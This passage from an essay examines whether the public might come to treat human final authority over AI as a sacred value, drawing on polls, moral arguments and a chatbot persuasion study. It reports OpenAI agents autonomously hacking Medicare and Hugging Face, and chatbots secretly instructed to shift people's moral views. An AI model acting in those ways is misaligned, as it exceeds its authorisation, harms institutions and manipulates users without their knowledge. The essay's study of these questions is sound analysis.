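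The Medicare breach may have worked better as a threat to a group. An American company's software had entered a national institution, and The Queenslander's *‘Unacceptable’: OpenAI agent hacks Medicare website* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese warned it might have affected other government systems. Iran's leaders built a sacred claim on resentment of foreign interference, but Albanese criticized OpenAI's conduct. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also describes emails and texts that reveal delays inside his government. Australians could reasonably blame a careless company or slow officials without deciding whether machines should make final decisions.

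Nobody had given these agents a decision to make, so people might conclude that companies should contain their systems better and still let a well-contained system sentence defendants. People would be more likely to moralize human decision authority if a system wrongly sent a man to prison and no official had the power to release him.

Australia's Robodebt scheme has already raised some of these issues. From 2015, the government automatically averaged people's yearly incomes and demanded repayment of welfare debts that many did not owe. The software was too simple to count as AI, but the government had removed most of the human checking. A royal commission heard from mothers whose sons had killed themselves, and in 2023 it called the scheme "crude and cruel". Its harshest findings were about the ministers and officials responsible. Identifiable victims can evidently cause outrage over an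 automated decision, but people may direct that outrage at the humans in charge.

People also disagree about what the Hugging Face incident meant. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called it "a warning shot". Higgins (2026) argues in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that OpenAI had not properly restricted its agents, and that journalists panicked because they accepted the industry's account of how powerful its products are. If most people come to agree with Higgins, they will probably remember the break-in as a case of negligence.

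Polls give only indirect evidence of any effect on opinion. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a survey from 18–21 September, about two months after the break-in and just before the Medicare disclosure. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, but wanted to slow its development rather than stop it. The timing is consistent with the break-in having affected opinion, but the polls cannot isolate its effect, because the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly called for slower development that same month and fears about jobs were widespread.

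*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll published in October in which eight in ten Americans thought the government should make it a priority to keep AI under human control. That is broad support, but people weigh a priority against other priorities, and none of these polls measured moral conviction. Asking the same Australians and New Zealanders Skitka's questions before and after the Medicare disclosure would have given much better evidence, since only the Australians had lost control of their own files.

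More events that could trigger moralization are likely, since OpenAI expects such attacks "to become more commonplace" (Rowe, 2026, *OpenAI models autonomously hacked into different AI company*). Repetition could strengthen a moral reaction, but people might instead come to see these break-ins like other data breaches, which rarely change anyone's principles.

### From existing principles to human final authority

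People could come to moralize human final authority over AI through moral piggybacking on any of four common principles. Each route requires a further step that people might not take.

**Protection from harm.** Courts should not expose people to avoidable harm. This principle supports a judge's power to overrule a sentencing system only if that power prevents more harm than it causes. Suppose a judge corrects half of the system's mistakes but wrongly overrules 2% of its correct recommendations. If the system gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, the judge corrects 50 mistakes and adds 18. If the system gets only 10 wrong, the judge corrects 5 and adds about 20. In the second case the veto does more harm than good, so the same principle is a reason to remove it.

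According to the accountability argument, a human must decide punishments because whoever punishes a person must be able to answer for it, and a machine can't be ashamed, lose its job or go to prison. But people can answer for decisions they didn't make. A car manufacturer answers for faulty brakes although no engineer decides when a particular car stops, and a minister could answer for a sentencing system in the same way. The argument works only if somebody must answer for each individual sentence and must have known the reasons for it. Many people probably believe that about prison, but fewer would insist on it for a parking fine.

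The argument from dignity is that defendants deserve to be judged by someone who can understand what prison would mean to them. If only another person can understand this, a person must pass the sentence. One weakness of this argument is that a judge with five minutes for each case may understand very little. Another is that a right to human judgement belongs to the defendant, who might want to give it up. A Black defendant who expects a racist judge could reasonably ask for an AI instead, and a community that let him choose would not be treating human judgement as sacred.

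The argument from dignity also depends on what people think machines are. Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct describes the company's AI as "not conscious", whereas Anthropic says it is "deeply uncertain" whether its model Claude could become sentient or have moral status, as BNN Bloomberg reports. If many people come to believe that AI systems understand suffering, it will be harder to justify human final authority on grounds of dignity.

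**Self-government.** People should be able to choose and remove whoever rules them. If no human can reverse a system's binding decisions, the system rules without anyone's continuing consent, so humans must keep final authority. This objection holds even if the system is more accurate than people, just as the case for elections holds even if a dictator is wise. But the principle protects the authority of the people as a whole, not that of each judge. Because it forbids only transfers of power that people cannot reverse, a parliament could let a system sentence burglars without review if it could later repeal the law.

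The arguments from accountability and self-government would therefore hold up better as AI systems improve, while people seem most likely to use the argument from harm now. This is a guess, since nobody appears to have tested which of these connections people make. Moral piggybacking also doesn't require a valid argument. Someone already angry about unaccountable bureaucrats may feel the connection to AI at once and never notice the missing step in the argument.

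### Carriers with reach and a reason to persist

Churches can spread a moral claim for generations, even through years when it is unpopular. *Magnifica Humanitas* already gives Catholic schools and preachers a text to repeat, although its prohibition covers only lethal and other irreversible decisions. Churches also have few reasons to drop the subject, since they don't make money from selling AI and lose little by restricting it.

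Legislators can back a claim about human authority over AI with penalties. Article 14 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that a person can understand their limits, reject or reverse their outputs, and stop them. Systems that help judges apply the law count as high-risk, and the Act's preamble says that final decisions in court must remain "a human-driven activity".

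Article 14 was supposed to apply from August 2026, but European lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it until 2 December 2027 for systems such as those used in courts, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. They kept the duty itself, so they evidently still thought it worth having. But the Act requires oversight in proportion to the risk, which is how legislatures usually treat a safeguard.

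Judges, doctors and pilots have a strong interest in keeping the final decision, because their income and standing depend on it. Their professions also train newcomers for years and can expel members who break the rules. Their interest makes them persistent advocates of human authority but not very persuasive ones, since the public may suspect them of protecting their jobs. They could also settle for signing off on decisions and collecting the fee while an AI system does the work.

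Schools reach nearly every child, which no profession does, but they have no independent interest in human authority and would teach it only if governments or churches told them to. Pupils who let AI make everyday choices for them may learn more from that habit than from lessons about human authority.

AI companies have greater reach than any of these, because hundreds of millions of people use their products. In September 2026, Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct to guide its models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Under the code, a model must never resist correction or shutdown, and breaking the rules to finish a task counts as failure. Microsoft plans to train its models on the code, so the models may pass on to users its view that "People matter more than AI".

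OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, went further on 30 November, writing that they would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than build it in a way that surrenders human control. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their argument that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system, one that reliably pursues what people want, if it were vastly beyond their understanding. This is close to the argument from self-government because it would apply even to a system that never did any harm.

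OpenAI's proposal is a schedule of limits on AI capability, although refusing to build something so valuable sounds like holding human control sacred. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before each step up in capability, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, and the limits could loosen as confidence in those safeguards grew. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes the same belief in human control as "both the reason to keep building AI" and the reason to limit it. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, by Suleyman, similarly combines keeping humanity in control with accelerating progress on global problems.

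Neither company has yet given up a profitable product for the principle, so it is hard to judge how sincere they are. Human control over AI can also mean control by the company that owns it. If a model never resists correction from its developer, this gives no power to a defendant, or even to the judge.

Churches and professions seem most likely to persist with the claim of human authority over AI, while legislators and schools could make it official. Companies could spread it fastest but would also have the most to gain from dropping it later.

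### Rites for human authority

Iran honours its nuclear programme with a national day. A rite for human final authority would have to honour the moment when a person takes responsibility for a decision, which is less visually striking. For example, courts could require judges to explain aloud, in their own words, why they accept or reject a system's recommendation. Officials could swear to sign only decisions they have considered themselves.

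A yearly day on which courts and hospitals worked without AI would celebrate human authority and test whether people could still work without it. The test would guard against honouring human authority after people had stopped deciding anything, because everyone in the courtroom would see if judges had forgotten how to sentence without the system.

Durkheim would have doubted that a ministry could make people care about such a day by decree. The drill might mean more after a real emergency in which people had switched off a dangerous system and managed without it. Even then, people who found the day slow and inconvenient might end it more attached to the system than to the judge.

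### Usefulness, party and distrust

Human authority can weaken without anyone opposing it. A judge who has accepted a good system's advice ninety-nine times will probably read the hundredth case less carefully, and a court with a long backlog may welcome the time she saves. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that companies with strict human oversight will lose business to companies that give it up, and that those who resist the pressure will eventually be replaced. Courts don't compete for customers, but they may face similar pressure because the governments that fund them compare costs.

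Party division is a more sudden danger. YouGov reports that in the September survey, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. If Americans start to see human control of AI as a Democratic cause, some Republicans may reject it for that reason. That hasn't clearly happened yet. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports concern in both parties about what AI will do to jobs, and the survey question about serious risks did not cover who should make decisions.

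The same article reports that Americans have little confidence in either party to manage AI. Final human authority always belongs to particular people, and many people don't trust them. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but they worried much more about people using AI to harm others. Someone who fears that people will misuse AI might not feel safer knowing that an official can overrule it.

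Distrust could also strengthen demand for control of AI by people outside government and the AI companies. In the same poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Distrust might increase support for a judge's veto if the public sees judges as independent, but reduce it if the public sees them as politicians.

### Chatbots and moral judgement

People increasingly ask AI systems for advice, so these systems might influence whether people think a human should make the final decision. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot can change moral judgements. They recruited 54 people through the University of Hong Kong and analysed the answers of 53, whose average age was 23. Each person rated how immoral eight scenarios were on a scale from 1 to 9. In one scenario, a judge took on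 a criminal case although the defendant was his friend.

After each rating, the participant talked with a chatbot for five minutes. In four of the eight rounds, the researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to change the participant's mind. It argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for a stricter view if the rating was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, the direction was random. In the other four rounds, the chatbot talked about neutral subjects such as cats and dogs. Participants rated each scenario again right after the conversation, and 47 of them did so once more about two weeks later.

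| Average immorality rating (1–9) | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral conversation (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The shifts towards a stricter view were statistically significant both immediately (p = 0.001) and two weeks later (p = 0.008), as were the shifts towards leniency (p < 0.001 both times). The immediate effect sizes ranged from 0.74 to 1.58 standard deviations, which is medium to large by psychologists' usual standard. At two weeks they ranged from 1.04 to either 2.07 or 2.27, because the abstract and the main text give different figures. Teng and colleagues write that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, but they found no significant difference between the second and third ratings.

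Regression to the mean is another possible explanation. People who give an unusually high or low rating tend to give a more moderate one when asked again, whatever happens in between. Because the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle, this tendency would produce the same pattern. The neutral scenarios don't rule it out by themselves, because their average combines high and low first ratings, which would move in opposite directions and largely cancel out. The researchers report that further analyses excluded it.

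In a separate comparison that ignored the direction of the argument, the chatbot's effect was clear right after the conversation (p < 0.001) and barely significant after two weeks (p = 0.043), with two outliers removed. The neutral conversations also never touched on the scenarios. Discussing the judge's conduct with a friend for five minutes, or just thinking about it, might have had a similar effect.

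Participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. The researchers infer that participants did not notice the manipulation, but people can like someone they notice is trying to persuade them. The effect on how severely participants wanted to punish the wrongdoers was small and inconsistent, and it had disappeared two weeks later (p = 0.62).

The researchers deliberately chose scenarios about which people had moderate views, so even if the effect is real, sacred values may be much harder to shift. Most people today probably have moderate views about human final authority, so chatbots could influence those views while they are still forming. They could push in either direction, and a model trained on Microsoft's code might well argue for human control. Whether people come to value human authority would then depend partly on the companies whose systems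 it is supposed to restrain.

Kulveit and colleagues worry more about culture as a whole than about individual conversations. They treat beliefs and practices as competing to spread, as genes do. So far, all beliefs and practices have needed people to carry them. A belief that helped its community could spread because the community prospered, and one that ruined its community usually disappeared with it. If AI systems come to write, select and pass on much of what people read, beliefs could spread because they suit the systems, even if they harm people.

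On this argument, a taboo that protects human authority might gradually weaken without anyone attacking it. Companies that profit from replacing human workers could also spend some of that profit on changing public opinion. But Kulveit and colleagues expect faster cultural change to produce "more absolutist moral frameworks", which could include an absolute rule about human authority.

The argument is a plausible conjecture, and nobody has measured such a selection effect on moral beliefs. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the mechanisms in such gradual scenarios but credits the scenarios with covering social, economic, cultural and political risks together. The conjecture also seems to require that people stop talking to one another about what matters to them, but for now priests, parents and colleagues still pass on moral views without chatbots.

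### The pace of delegation

Teng and colleagues cite an estimate that ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users less than four years after its launch. Headlines and some individuals can become more moralistic about a technology within weeks, fast enough to keep up with such rapid adoption. Opposition to GM food and the Iranian claim to enrichment took between two and eight years to develop. If attachment to human authority grew as quickly, it could still influence which decisions courts and hospitals hand over to AI.

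The smoking case is less encouraging because change was slow. Domestic flights became smoke-free roughly 26 years after the Surgeon General's report, and 26 years after ChatGPT's launch will be 2048. Reverence for the Constitution took generations to develop. An office that had let an AI system make its decisions for that long would probably have few people left who remembered how to do the job.

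Using a chatbot is not the same as giving it authority, however, and delegation will be uneven. A company can hand over customer service quickly, while a parliament may debate for years before it lets a machine sentence defendants. Laws can also come before the moral change. Local smoking bans changed attitudes as well as reflecting them, and Americans obeyed the Constitution long before they venerated it. A law that keeps human judges in charge could preserve their authority for a generation while people become attached to it, but only if legislators leave the law in force when it becomes expensive.

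### Testing for a sacred value

The Iranian experiment with three deals can be adapted to test whether people hold human final authority sacred. Participants would first answer the four-option question about letting a sentencing system's decisions stand. Each would then read one of three proposals about a system that makes exactly as many mistakes as judges do:

- **Plain exchange:** This country and its neighbours all make the system's rulings irreversible, so that no judge, minister or parliament can ever change them.
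- **Payment:** The same agreement, and an international fund also pays every adult 1,000 dollars a year.
- **Threat:** The same agreement, but the neighbours will impose tariffs if this country refuses.

Because the system is no more accurate than a judge, the payment is only a material benefit and brings no gain in justice. Participants would rate their approval from 1 to 7. They could also rate their own anger, since they can discuss the subject without the danger that Iranians faced.

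All the numbers in this table are invented. They are based on a hypothetical sample of 3,000 participants, of whom 600 chose the absolute answer, with equal numbers reading each proposal.

| Invented average approval (1–7) | Plain exchange | Payment | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other participants, in either result | 3.6 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Absolute answer, sacred result | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Absolute answer, non-sacred result | 2.4 | 3.0 | 2.5 |

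In both results the people who gave the absolute answer dislike the plain exchange equally, so that rating alone cannot identify a sacred value. The reaction to money does. In the sacred result, the payment lowers their approval by 0.5 points while raising everyone else's by 0.5:

(1.9 − 2.4) − (4.1 − 3.6) = −1.0

In the non-sacred result it raises approval in both groups by about the same amount:

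(3.0 − 2.4) − (4.1 − 3.6) = +0.1

If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error of this comparison is about 0.17. Chance could then easily produce a difference of +0.1, but almost certainly not one of −1.0. The drop of 0.5 among people who gave the absolute answer is a third of a standard deviation, close to the effect on approval that the Iranian energy experiment implied. Researchers should usually detect a drop of that size with 200 such people reading each proposal, but would probably miss it with 25, roughly the number in the Iranian weapons experiment.

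A backfire effect could have causes other than a sacred attachment to human authority. A generous payment might make people suspect that the system is worse than they have been told, so researchers should ask afterwards how accurate they think it is. People might also object to irreversible rulings of any kind. To check this, another group could read the same three proposals about a panel of human judges whose sentences nobody can overturn. If the payment caused just as much anger in this group, participants would be defending the right of appeal, whoever made the ruling.

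A fourth proposal could offer half as many wrongful convictions instead of money. This would turn a taboo trade-off into a tragic one, because refusing would mean that more innocent people are convicted. Some of those who had angrily refused 1,000 dollars a year would probably accept this offer, and their answers would show how much of the apparent sacred value remains when the machine wrongly convicts fewer people than the judge does.
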